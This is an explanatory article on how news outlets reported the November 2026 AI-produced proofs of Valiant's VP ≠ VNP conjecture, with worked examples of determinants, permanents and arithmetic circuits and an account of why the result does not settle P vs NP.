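# How the press reported the 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP, and what they mean for P vs NP

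## What are P vs NP and VP vs VNP, and what was proved in November 2026?

P vs NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. VP vs VNP is the algebraic counterpart, and concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute polynomials. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that VP and VNP are different. On November 23, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, found and written by its model Claude. A few hours later, its competitor OpenAI published a second proof. P vs NP is still open.

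P vs NP and VP vs VNP have similar names, and news reports of the proofs often confused the two. Telling them apart takes some fairly simple definitions.

### Finding and checking

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an everyday example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Suppose Meta wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Given a list of 300 names, a computer can quickly check all 44,850 pairs. The obvious way to find such a list is to try every group of 300, but even 1,000 users form so many of these groups that the number has more than 260 digits. Starting from small groups of friends and merging them doesn't seem to work well either. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups.

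"Quickly" here means in polynomial time. A computer solves a problem in polynomial time if the number of steps, for an input of size n, stays below a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The Facebook puzzle is in NP when phrased as "does this network contain k people who are all friends?", with both the network and k as part of the input. If k were always 300, the problem would also be in P, because trying all the groups would take roughly n^300 steps, which is polynomial but far too many to be practical.

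Every problem in P is also in NP. P vs NP is the question of whether every problem in NP is also in P. The puzzle about friends is equivalent to many other problems, such as coloring a map with three colors so that no neighboring countries match, or finding values for the variables of a logical formula that make it true. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of these problems. A fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for the rest, and P would equal NP.

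### Two polynomials that differ in their signs

VP and VNP are classes of polynomials, and two polynomials carry most of the story. Take a square table of numbers, a matrix. Pick one entry from each row, never using the same column twice, and multiply the picks together. Do this in every possible way and add up the products. The sum is the permanent of the matrix. The determinant, familiar from linear algebra courses, is a sum of the same products, except that half of them carry a minus sign. (The sign is minus when it takes an odd number of swaps to put the chosen columns back in order.)

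For a 2×2 matrix there are only two products. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026), an explainer on a glossary site, uses the matrix with 1, 2 in the first row and 3, 4 in the second:

- Determinant: 1×4 − 2×3 = −2
- Permanent: 1×4 + 2×3 = 10

A 3×3 matrix has six products. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, fills one with the numbers 1 to 9, so that the rows are 1, 2, 3, then 4, 5, 6, then 7, 8, 9:

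- Determinant: 45 + 84 + 96 − 105 − 72 − 48 = 0
- Permanent: 45 + 84 + 96 + 105 + 72 + 48 = 450

An n×n matrix has n! products (n factorial, or 1×2×3×…×n), and by n = 30 that is a 33-digit number, so nobody computes a large determinant by writing them all out. The standard shortcut is Gaussian elimination. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so one can turn every entry below the diagonal into 0 this way and then multiply the diagonal entries. In Gil's matrix, subtracting 4 times the first row from the second and 7 times the first row from the third turns the lower rows into 0, −3, −6 and 0, −6, −12. Subtracting twice the new second row from the new third then makes the third row all zeros. The diagonal is now 1, −3, 0, and its product is 0, as it should be. For an n×n matrix, this procedure takes about n³ operations.

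The same elimination doesn't work for the permanent, because it changes the permanent's value. In the 2×2 matrix, subtracting 3 times the first row from the second leaves 1, 2 above 0, −2. The determinant is still −2, but the permanent changes from 10 to −2. Elimination depends on unwanted products cancelling in pairs, and they cancel because of the minus signs that the permanent doesn't have.

There is something better than adding up n! products, a formula due to the mathematician Herbert Ryser. Choose a set of columns. In each row, add up the entries that lie in those columns, then multiply the row sums together. Repeat for every possible set of columns and add the results, with a minus sign whenever the number of columns left out is odd. For the 2×2 matrix, both columns together give 3×7 = 21, the first column alone gives 1×3 = 3, the second alone gives 2×4 = 8, and 21 − 3 − 8 = 10. But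 n columns have 2^n possible sets, so each extra column doubles the work. Naru News compares the rough costs, leaving out constant factors. The figures for the determinant are for a method that avoids division, which is why they grow as n⁴ and not as n³:

| Size of matrix | Number of products, n! | Determinant, about n⁴ | Permanent by Ryser's formula, about n² × 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 3,628,800 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
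| 20×20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 160,000 | 420 million |
| 30×30 | 2.7 × 10^32 | 810,000 | 970 billion |

Even with the best known method, the work of computing the permanent doubles in this way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the best known upper bound at about 2^n.

The permanent has the same formula as the determinant, but without the minus signs, and it comes up often in counting problems. If a matrix has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 where they can't, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Valiant showed in 1979 that computing the permanent, even of a matrix of zeros and ones, is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

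### Circuits, VP and VNP

Proving that the permanent has no shortcut requires a definition of a shortcut, and Valiant's allowed only arithmetic. An arithmetic circuit builds a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication, and it can reuse intermediate results any number of times. Its size is the number of operations. The permanent of a 2×2 matrix has a circuit of size 3, with two multiplications and one addition. Reuse can keep a circuit small. For example, (x + y)^8 has nine terms when written out, but a circuit of size 4 can compute it with one addition and three squarings.

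A circuit can't test whether an entry is zero, read its binary digits, or choose the next step based on its value. It has to produce the right polynomial, whatever numbers someone later puts in. Division isn't allowed either, which rules out Gaussian elimination in its usual form. But the determinant can still be computed in polynomial size using only additions and multiplications, with an algorithm that Stuart Berkowitz published in 1984.

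The V in VP and VNP stands for Valiant. Both classes contain families of polynomials, with one polynomial for every n, such as the determinants of 1×1, 2×2, 3×3 matrices and so on. A family belongs to VP if arithmetic circuits of polynomial size can compute it and its degree is at most polynomial in n. The condition on degree is needed because just thirty squarings in a row raise x to the power of about a billion. The determinant is in VP because Berkowitz's algorithm gives polynomial-size circuits for it.

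A family of polynomials is in VNP if it can be produced by taking a family in VP, choosing some of its variables, and summing each polynomial over all ways of setting those variables to 0 or 1. A polynomial number of variables has exponentially many settings, so the sum may be enormously long even though each term is easy to compute.

Ryser's formula has this form. Each column has a switch e, which is 1 if the column is in the chosen set and 0 if it isn't. For each setting of the switches, a small circuit computes the signed product of the row sums, where the sign is the product of the factors 2e − 1. Summing over all 2^n settings gives the permanent, so the permanent is in VNP.

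VNP contains all of VP, since the number of switches can be zero. Valiant also showed that the permanent is complete for VNP, meaning that one can obtain any family in VNP by writing variables and constants into a matrix of polynomial size and taking its permanent. (This holds over ordinary numbers and every other number system except one kind, discussed below.) If the permanent had circuits of polynomial size, so would everything in VNP, and VP would equal VNP. Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is therefore equivalent to saying that no arithmetic circuits of polynomial size compute the permanent.

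The settings of the switches correspond to the candidate solutions of an NP problem. Solving an NP problem means deciding whether at least one candidate passes the test. A polynomial in VNP is instead the sum of the values of all the candidates, so computing it is closer to counting solutions than to finding one.

Proving that something has no small circuit is very hard, and before November 2026 there had been very little progress on this problem. According to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), the best lower bound for the permanent of an n×n matrix against general circuits had stood at about n² log n for more than forty years. Any circuit needs on the order of n² operations just to read the matrix's n² entries, so the best known bound was only a logarithmic factor above the trivial one.

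### Two papers in one evening

Anthropic's paper went up first. 新智元 reports that Anthropic merged its files into its public GitHub repository at 05:43 Beijing time on November 24, and that OpenAI did the same at 09:30, 3 hours and 47 minutes later. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, also dates both releases to November 24, about four hours apart. In New York it was still the afternoon and evening of November 23, and time zones explain most of the disagreement between reports about the date. For example, miho (2026), in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, a news item on the Czech site Root.cz, gives November 23.

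Anthropic's 70-page paper, *VP ≠ VNP over every field*, lists no human authors, only "Claude · Anthropic". According to Anthropic, as reported in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), a version of Claude used only for in-house research found the proof, drafted the paper and translated the argument into formal code, while the company's human researchers helped make the text more readable. The formal proof has roughly 73,000 lines in 324 files. It is in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind. The bibliography has more than a hundred entries, including a 1918 paper by Hardy and Ramanujan and a manuscript by OpenAI.

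OpenAI's paper is 30 pages long, less than half the length of the other paper, and comes with 440,000 lines of Lean code, about six times as many. It lists only "OpenAI" as the author, and the company attributed the work to an unnamed internal model. The figures for OpenAI come from 新智元, which adds that neither company disclosed how long its model had worked on the problem.

The order of publication is undisputed, but there may be a small dispute over who reached the result first. WATTBA's *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a report on a Dutch technology site, notes that OpenAI dates its result to November 6, seventeen days before it published anything. OpenAI offered no evidence for that date, according to 新智元, and wrote in its repository that it would leave priority to mathematicians to decide.

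### How large the bounds are

Both papers prove a lower bound for the permanent, a number of operations that no circuit can get below. For an n×n matrix the bounds are:

- Anthropic: 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3))
- OpenAI: exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4)))

Ω means "at least some fixed positive constant times this, once n is large enough", and neither formula gives the constant. The exp in the other formula is a power of e, while Anthropic's formula uses a power of 2, but switching between them only changes that constant. The two results differ in the exponent on the logarithm, which is 4/3 in Anthropic's bound and 5/4 in the other, so Anthropic's bound is stronger for large n.

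Faisal writes Anthropic's bound in a form that is easier to grasp, as n raised to the power c × (log n)^(1/3), where c is the hidden constant. This is the same expression because n equals 2^(log n) when the logarithm is to base 2. A polynomial such as n³ or n^100 has a fixed exponent, whereas the exponent in Anthropic's bound grows in proportion to the cube root of log n. It eventually passes any fixed exponent, and from then on the bound is larger than that polynomial. A bound that eventually exceeds every polynomial in this way is called "superpolynomial", and VP ≠ VNP requires nothing stronger.

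The bounds may not exceed a given polynomial n^k until n is very large, though. If, for illustration, we set the hidden constant to 1 and use base-2 logarithms for both papers, Anthropic's bound exceeds n^k when the cube root of log n exceeds k, so when n is larger than 2^(k³). OpenAI's bound exceeds n^k when the fourth root of log n exceeds k, so when n is larger than 2^(k⁴).

| Polynomial | Anthropic's bound exceeds it once n passes | OpenAI's bound exceeds it once n passes |
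|---|---|---|
| n² | 2^8 = 256 | 2^16 = 65,536 |
| n³ | 2^27, about 134 million | 2^81, about 2.4 × 10^24 |
| n⁴ | 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19 | 2^256, about 1.2 × 10^77 |

Anthropic's bound exceeds n³ only when the matrix has at least 134 million rows and as many columns. These thresholds are very sensitive to the constant. If it were 1/2 instead of 1, the bound would not exceed n³ until n had 66 digits. The numbers illustrate how slowly the bound grows and are not predictions about actual matrices.

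The bound is also far below 2^n. At n = 256, with the constant still set to 1, Anthropic's bound is 65,536 operations, the number of entries in the matrix, while the best known method takes about 2^256, a 78-digit number. At n = 134 million, the bound is about 2.4 × 10^24, while 2^n has about 40 million digits. The gap is so large because, when both are written as powers of 2, the bound's exponent is only a modest power of log n, while the exponent of 2^n is n itself. The number of operations the permanent actually requires could be almost anywhere between the two. For instance, neither theorem rules out a circuit of size n^(log n), which would be far smaller than 2^n.

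The theorem has a consequence that can be stated without circuits. For 2×2 matrices, flipping a sign turns a permanent into a determinant: the permanent of a, b over c, d is ad + bc, and so is the determinant of a, −b over c, d. From 3×3 on, no choice of signs works, and writing the permanent as a determinant requires a bigger matrix, whose entries may be constants and simple expressions in the original entries. Aaronson points out that Anthropic's result immediately implies that, for an n×n permanent, the bigger matrix's number of rows must grow at least as fast as exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), which is faster than any polynomial. Proving that the number of rows must grow this way was the first goal of Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni's Geometric Complexity Theory, which uses algebraic geometry and the theory of symmetries. Neither new proof uses that approach.

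Besides exact circuits, both papers cover circuits that can approximate the permanent as closely as one likes without getting bigger. This stronger result is in OpenAI's paper but not in its Lean files, which cover only exact circuits, as 新智元 notes.

### Every field, with one exception for the permanent

The phrase "over every field" in Anthropic's title is correct, and so is Aaronson's description of the lower bounds for the permanent as holding over all fields except those of characteristic 2.

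A field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything other than zero. The rational, real and complex numbers are fields, and so are the remainders after division by a prime. The characteristic of a field is the smallest number of ones that add up to 0, or 0 if they never do, as in the real numbers. In characteristic 2, 1 + 1 = 0, so 1 equals −1 and minus signs make no difference. The determinant and the permanent differ only in their signs, so they become the same polynomial, and the permanent is easy to compute. For the same reason, the determinant and permanent of a matrix of whole numbers are always both even or both odd. In the examples above, −2 and 10 are both even, and so are 0 and 450.

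So in characteristic 2 the permanent is in VP, and separating VNP from VP requires a harder polynomial. Anthropic's paper uses the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, which is a sum of some of the products in the permanent. If the entry in row 1, column 2 represents a step from city 1 to city 2, and so on, the polynomial includes only the products whose steps form a round trip that visits every city once. In the 3×3 matrix with entries 1 to 9, two of the six products qualify. The trip 1→2→3→1 gives 2×6×7 = 84 and the trip 1→3→2→1 gives 3×8×4 = 96, so the polynomial has the value 180. This polynomial is in VNP over any field, and it doesn't turn into a determinant when the signs disappear. According to Faisal, Anthropic's paper has the same lower bound for it over every field, including those of characteristic 2, so VP and VNP differ over all of them.

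### How the proofs work

In Aaronson's description, both proofs perform a highly nontrivial "compression" or "shortening" and finish with a diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization is Georg Cantor's way of showing that a list is incomplete by building something that differs from the first item in the first place, from the second item in the second place and so on, so that it can't be anywhere on the list. In complexity theory the list usually consists of all computations below a certain size, and one builds a task that none of them performs. The new task must not be too hard itself (here it has to stay within VNP), which is presumably why the compression is needed. According to Fortnow, on Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof uses a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, a tool that Volker Strassen developed in his work on fast matrix multiplication,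 to split the problem into two cases. Diagonalization handles one case, and a rank argument handles the other. A rank argument generally attaches a matrix to each polynomial, shows that a small circuit forces the matrix to have low rank, and then finds a polynomial whose matrix has high rank. It is less clear how much of this applies to OpenAI's proof. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar, from what little he had understood a day after publication; 张 reports some shared ideas and differences at key steps; 新智元 describes two separate routes. The different exponents, 4/3 and 5/4, do suggest that the arguments differ somewhere.

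## Does proving VP ≠ VNP settle P vs NP?

Proving VP ≠ VNP does not settle P vs NP. A strong form of P ≠ NP would imply VP ≠ VNP, but nobody knows how to prove the converse, and P could still equal NP. When the physicist Daniel Harlow asked Aaronson whether the new result had raised his confidence in P ≠ NP, Aaronson said it had gone from 95% to 96%.

### Polynomials and their values

VP vs VNP is about polynomials, while P vs NP is about strings of 0s and 1s. The difference matters for a polynomial like x² − x, which equals 0 when x is 0 or 1 but isn't the zero polynomial, because it equals 2 when x is 2. A program that only receives 0s and 1s can treat x² − x and 0 as the same thing, but an arithmetic circuit can't, because it has to compute one particular polynomial. *Polynomial formulations as a barrier for reduction-based hardness proofs* (2022) states in its definitions that the circuit's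 polynomial has to be identical to the intended one, and that agreeing with it on every input isn't enough.

The permanent of a 2×2 matrix is ad + bc. If the entries are all 0 or 1, the polynomial a²d + bc³ has the same value as the permanent, because raising 0 or 1 to a positive power doesn't change it. For a matrix of any size, infinitely many other polynomials match the permanent in this way. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent itself has no small circuits, but one of these other polynomials might.

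A fast Boolean method would produce such a stand-in. A Boolean circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates that act on bits, and arithmetic can imitate all three: x AND y is xy, NOT x is 1 − x, and x OR y is x + y − xy. Suppose that Boolean circuits of polynomial size could produce the binary digits of the permanent of any matrix of 0s and 1s. Translating them gate by gate, and adding up the digits with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, would give arithmetic circuits of polynomial size that are right on every such matrix. This wouldn't contradict the new theorem, because the circuits would compute a different polynomial, which gives wrong answers for some other matrices.

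The exact polynomial is also more useful than a stand-in, because a small circuit for it can count solutions with a single evaluation, and a small circuit for a stand-in generally can't. For example, x + y − xy is 1 for the three of the four 0/1 settings of x and y that make "x OR y" true, and 0 for the other. Setting both variables to 1/2 gives 3/4, the fraction of settings that make "x OR y" true. This works because the value at 1/2 of any polynomial without squares or higher powers is its average over all 0/1 settings. The polynomial 1 − (1 − x)²(1 − y) also equals "x OR y" on 0s and 1s, but it contains a square, and at 1/2 it gives 7/8 instead of 3/4.

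Computers can also do things with bits that have no arithmetic equivalent. For example, they can check whether a number is even, but no polynomial is 0 at every even number and 1 at every odd one. The permanent and determinant of a matrix of whole numbers are either both even or both odd, so a computer can find the permanent's last binary digit by computing the determinant. This trick probably doesn't extend much further. Valiant proved in 1979 that a fast method for finding the permanent's remainder after division by 3, or by any other number that isn't a power of two, would have the drastic consequence that any problem with a single, easily checked answer would also be easy to solve.

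On Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives another reason to think that arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. Deciding whether any setting of the variables makes a logical formula true is as hard as any problem in NP, even when the formula is an AND of ORs. The algebraic counterpart is deciding whether a VP circuit computes anything other than the zero polynomial. This is easy with random numbers, because a nonzero polynomial of low degree is rarely zero at a random point. For example, x² − x is zero at both 0 and 1, but it is nonzero at 99 of the 100 whole numbers from 1 to 100.

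### Bürgisser's theorem

Peter Bürgisser's *Cook's versus Valiant's hypothesis* (2000) contains the main theorem connecting the two questions. (Stephen Cook's hypothesis is P ≠ NP.) The theorem is that if VP = VNP, then every problem in NP has Boolean circuits of polynomial size. Over some fields, the theorem depends on the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

P/poly is the class of problems that have such circuits. A program for a problem in P must handle inputs of every length, while P/poly allows a separate circuit for each length, however hard those circuits are to find. P/poly contains all of P, since one can unroll a fast program into a small circuit for each length. It also contains some problems that no program can solve. So the circuit form of P ≠ NP, which states that NP is not contained in P/poly, is stronger than P ≠ NP.

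The theorem needs no unproved hypothesis over finite fields. The simplest case is the field with two elements, for which *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (Bürgisser, 2024) refers to earlier work by Valiant. In this field, multiplication is AND and addition is "exclusive or" (since 1 + 1 = 0), so an arithmetic circuit is a Boolean circuit. The sum over candidate solutions that defines a polynomial in VNP then shows only whether the number of solutions is odd.

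If VP = VNP, then small circuits can tell whether an NP problem has an odd number of solutions. This doesn't always show whether a solution exists, because two solutions would look the same as none. Valiant and Vijay Vazirani solved this in 1986 by adding random conditions. If the problem has any solutions, these conditions have a reasonable chance of leaving exactly one, so enough attempts will almost certainly produce an odd count. Some fixed list of conditions works for all inputs of a given length, and the circuit for that length can include it. *Symmetric Determinantal Representation of Formulas and Weakly Skew Circuits* (2010) uses this chain of results for fields of characteristic 2.

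The rational, real and complex numbers are harder to deal with because an arithmetic circuit may use any constant, even one with infinitely many digits, without the digits counting toward its size. A Boolean circuit can't store such a constant. According to Bürgisser's survey, the theorem's proof uses the generalized Riemann hypothesis to eliminate these constants. The theorem doesn't need the hypothesis if the circuits may only use simple constants such as 0 and 1, as *An overview of mathematical issues arising in the Geometric complexity theory approach* (2009) points out.

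We can get rid of the constants by replacing them with whole numbers and computing with remainders. For example, a circuit can compute x² + y² as (x + iy)(x − iy), where i is the square root of −1. If we only keep remainders after division by 13, then 5 can take the place of i, because 5² = 25 is one less than a multiple of 13. For x = 2 and y = 1, the circuit computes 7 × (−3) = −21, which has remainder 5, the same as 2² + 1². The remainder is the full answer because 13 is larger than the answer. The permanent of an n×n matrix of 0s and 1s is at most n!, so a prime somewhat larger than n! is big enough, and such a prime doesn't have too many digits.

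But the same prime has to work for all the constants in the circuit at once. Even for i alone, 13 works but 7 doesn't, since no square is one less than a multiple of 7. With many complicated constants, suitable primes might be so rare that even the smallest has too many digits for a polynomial-size circuit. The generalized Riemann hypothesis rules this out. Bürgisser concludes that if VP = VNP over such a field, small Boolean circuits can count the solutions to NP problems, which is stronger than deciding whether a solution exists.

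### Does the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis remove the condition?

On November 20, 2026, three days before the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. This proof doesn't make Bürgisser's theorem unconditional, because mathematicians use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for several different statements, and Bürgisser's argument relies on a different one.

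Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the proof as covering the version for Dirichlet L-functions. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that this version concerns how evenly the primes are spread among the possible remainders. This is enough for the constant i, which has a replacement for an odd prime exactly when the prime leaves remainder 1 after division by 4. But no rule based on remainders, whatever the divisor, determines which primes have a replacement for the cube root of 2. For example, 7 and 31 both leave remainder 7 after division by 24, but 31 has a replacement because 4³ = 64 is two more than a multiple of 31, while 7 has none because no cube is two more than a multiple of 7.

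Constants like this require the hypothesis about Dedekind zeta functions. There is one such function for each number field, a number system made by adding roots of polynomials, such as the cube root of 2, to the rational numbers. Cook (2026), in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this version the next rung on the ladder, and mathematicians were still working on it in early December. Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real* (2026) proves it for totally real and CM fields, which do not include the field made by adding the cube root of 2.

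A weaker statement than the full hypothesis may be enough. In *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, Cureton and Thorner (2026) prove such a statement for every number field. The full hypothesis excludes zeros with real part above 1/2. They first excluded zeros with real part above 1 − 1/6000, and by late November they had improved this bound to 31/32. Ignoring smaller factors, the count of suitable primes up to x is then off by at most about x^(31/32), compared with √x under the full hypothesis. This error has to be smaller than the count itself. If one prime in D is suitable, that happens once x is larger than D^32, instead of D² under the full hypothesis. The primes may therefore have sixteen times as many digits, which is still a polynomial number.

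Topologists have already made this substitution. Baldwin and Sivek (2026), in *3-manifold decision problems and Riemann hypotheses*, use the recent work to remove the generalized Riemann hypothesis as a condition from several results about knots and three-dimensional spaces. Ian Agol (2026) pointed out in October that the weaker version for Dedekind zeta functions was enough for recognizing knots. Like Bürgisser's theorem, these results replace solutions in complex numbers with solutions modulo a prime, so the same substitution should work for his theorem, though this is an inference from the similarity of the arguments. *The Limited Power of Powering* (2011) called it an intriguing question whether the condition could be removed.

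Bürgisser's theorem begins with "if VP = VNP", which the new theorem shows is false over the rational, real and complex numbers. Those are the cases where Bürgisser's theorem needed a Riemann hypothesis. An "if A, then B" statement is automatically true when A is false, so in those cases the theorem no longer depends on any Riemann hypothesis, but it's no longer of much use either. Its proof is still useful because it also works for somewhat larger circuits. For example, if the permanent has circuits of size n^(log n), which neither new proof rules out, then NP problems have Boolean circuits of roughly that kind of size too. Over the complex numbers, that conclusion still relies on a statement about zeros.

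### Why there is no converse

Bürgisser's theorem is equivalent to the statement that if some problem in NP has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits, then VP ≠ VNP. Anyone who had proved this circuit form of P ≠ NP before November would therefore have proved VP ≠ VNP too, which is why Bürgisser's survey describes VP ≠ VNP as something one has to show first. The theorem doesn't establish the converse, so a proof of VP ≠ VNP doesn't let us conclude that some problem in NP has no polynomial-size circuits.

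Proving the converse would mean showing that if P = NP, then the permanent has small arithmetic circuits. If P = NP, finding solutions would be easy, and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1983 that estimating how many there are, to within any fixed percentage, would be easy too. Nobody knows whether counting them exactly, which the permanent requires, would also be easy.

Even if exact counting were easy, one would still have to turn a fast program for the permanent's values into a small circuit for the polynomial. Pascal Koiran and Sylvain Perifel's *Interpolation in Valiant's theory* (2007) asks whether this is always possible. If it is, then VP ≠ VNP implies that no fast program can compute the permanent, even one that works directly with the bits of the numbers. That would be a major theorem, but it wouldn't prove P ≠ NP, because P = NP might hold even if exact counting is hard.

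According to Fortnow, the Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP is the claim that no polynomial-size Boolean circuits of depth about (log n)² can count the solutions to NP problems, rather than P ≠ NP, as the names suggest. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and for n = 1,000 the limit is about 100. The claim restricts depth because every VP circuit can be converted into one this shallow. It is weaker than the circuit form of P ≠ NP, since counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, and shallow circuits are at most as powerful as deep ones. VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply even this weaker claim, which would itself be a major result.

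The table shows what the new theorem excludes. "Small" means polynomial-size.

| | VP = VNP | VP ≠ VNP |
|---|---|---|
| P = NP | Ruled out in November 2026 | Still possible |
| P ≠ NP, but all NP problems have small Boolean circuits | Ruled out in November 2026 | Still possible |
| P ≠ NP, and some NP problem has no small Boolean circuits | Already ruled out by Bürgisser's theorem, under its conditions | Still possible, and what most experts expect |

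The column for VP ≠ VNP has not changed. In its top row, computers can quickly solve every problem in NP, but computing the permanent with only additions and multiplications takes more than polynomially many steps. No known theorem rules out this combination.

The middle row also shows that the opposite result wouldn't have settled P vs NP. If VP had turned out to equal VNP, NP problems would have had small circuits (given the hypothesis where necessary), but there might have been no fast way to find them. Few people expect both to be true. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1982 that if NP problems have small circuits, a hierarchy of classes above NP collapses to its second level.

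### Two popular explanations

Naru News has a box titled "A common mix-up" about the claim that P ≠ NP is solved because someone has proved VP ≠ VNP. It calls this claim "wrong on two counts". One concerns how far people had checked the proof by November 25. The other is that VP ≠ VNP wouldn't settle P ≠ NP even if the proof is right, and Naru News adds that Anthropic's paper says so too. The box also correctly says that P ≠ NP "in its circuit form" would imply VP ≠ VNP, and that for some kinds of numbers this implication requires another conjecture.

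The box's explanation of the reason is a little looser, though not in a way that affects its conclusion. Naru News writes that an arithmetic circuit must give the right result for all numbers, not just 0 and 1. For real or complex numbers, this is equivalent to computing the right polynomial. In the field with two elements it isn't, because 0 and 1 are the only numbers there, and x² − x is zero at both without being the zero polynomial. The box also says that ordinary computers have far more freedom to find shortcuts. They do have freedoms that arithmetic circuits lack, but arithmetic circuits can use constants with infinitely many digits, which is where the "another conjecture" comes from.

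Gil's three-minute account is also mostly accurate. Gil correctly says that computing the permanent is NP-hard even for matrices of 0s and 1s, and that the new theorem rules out arithmetic circuits of polynomial size. The second claim is about the permanent as a polynomial. The theorem doesn't exclude a small arithmetic circuit that gives the right value on all matrices of 0s and 1s.

The mistake comes near the end, where Gil concludes that for P to equal NP, there must be a trick for computing permanents with AND, OR and NOT. This reverses the implication. Because the permanent is NP-hard, a fast method for computing it would make P equal to NP, but P = NP wouldn't necessarily provide such a method, and the permanent may well be harder than anything in NP. Fortnow mentions a theorem by Seinosuke Toda that suggests this, since it shows that a fast method for the permanent would also solve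 every problem in the hierarchy above NP. Gil's sentence would be correct if it were about exact counting, which can be easy only if there is a way of computing permanents that goes beyond addition and multiplication. His closing joke, that a reader who finds such a trick should claim the $1 million, is more accurate, because a fast method for all matrices of 0s and 1s would prove P = NP.

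## What did the headlines say, and what does "47-year-old problem" refer to?

The "47-year-old problem" in the headlines is VP vs VNP, which Valiant posed in 1979. P vs NP is 55 years old. Several headlines gave the problem's age but not its name, and the articles often mentioned P vs NP early on, so readers could easily think that P vs NP was the problem in the headline.

### From "claims" to "proved"

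Several outlets reported the proof as a claim. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報, 2026) did so in *Claude再挑戰數學界47年難題宣稱證明 VP≠VNP，但尚待學界驗證*, adding that academics had yet to verify it. Faisal also used the word "claims" on the Pakistani site Paktechstan. In *VP ≠ VNP. Искусственный интеллект Claude претендует на решение 47-летней математической загадки*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) wrote that Claude "lays claim" to a solution. On the Chinese site DoNews, 杨 (2026) wrote in *Anthropic、OpenAI 各自宣称证明代数复杂度猜想 VP≠VNP* that Anthropic and OpenAI had each claimed a proof.

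Other outlets described the publication without judging it. The German site heise online (2026) reported a "math race" with "almost simultaneous proofs", and miho wrote on Root.cz that the companies had submitted proofs. On the Spanish blog Microsiervos, Alvy's *Avances matemáticos de ayer y hoy* (2026) listed VP ≠ VNP next to news about matrix multiplication and the Riemann hypothesis. Life.ru's *Нейросеть Claude заявила о решении математической задачи 47-летней давности* (2026) attributed the announcement to Claude itself. Anthropic published the paper, though it lists Claude as its only author.

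Two headlines went further. 新智元 wrote that someone had "proved" the algebraic version of P ≠ NP, and Kowal (2026), in *Claude zmierzył się z matematycznym problemem sprzed 47 lat* on the Polish site CHIP, wrote that Claude had cracked the problem in the blink of an eye. A later article from Pakistan, The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026), named the wrong problem in its headline, P vs NP instead of VP vs VNP.

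The table gives the headlines in translation, some of them shortened.

| Source | Date | Headline | Verb | How P vs NP appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipov, SecurityLab (Russian) | Nov 24 | VP ≠ VNP. AI Claude lays claim to solving a 47-year-old mathematical riddle | lays claim | Summary: "algebraic analogue" of P vs NP |
| Faisal, Paktechstan (English) | Nov 24 | Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture | claims | Text: "algebraic analogue" |
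| heise online (German) | Nov 24 | Math race: Anthropic and OpenAI with almost simultaneous proofs of VP ≠ VNP | none; "present" in the teaser | Not in headline or teaser |
| Life.ru (Russian) | Nov 24 | Neural network Claude announces solution of 47-year-old mathematical problem | announces | Not in headline or summary |
| 自由時報, Liberty Times (Chinese) | Nov 24 | Claude tackles 47-year-old math problem, claims to prove VP≠VNP, but awaits academic verification | claims | Not in headline |
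| Kowal, CHIP (Polish) | Nov 24 | Claude tackled a 47-year-old mathematical problem. Cracked it in the blink of an eye | cracked | Text: "algebraic counterpart" |
| 新智元, on Phoenix (Chinese) | Nov 25 | After the Riemann hypothesis, the algebraic version of P≠NP is proved | proved | Headline: "algebraic version" |
| Alvy, Microsiervos (Spanish) | Nov 25 | Mathematical advances of yesterday and today: VP ≠ VNP, matrix multiplications, questions about Riemann | none; "announce having proved" in the summary | Not in headline or summary |
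| 杨, DoNews (Chinese) | Nov 25 | Anthropic and OpenAI each claim to prove algebraic complexity conjecture VP≠VNP | claim | Text: algebraic offshoot of P vs NP |
| Naru News (Japanese and English) | Nov 25 | What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture (P ≠ NP for addition and multiplication)? | none | Headline, as shown |
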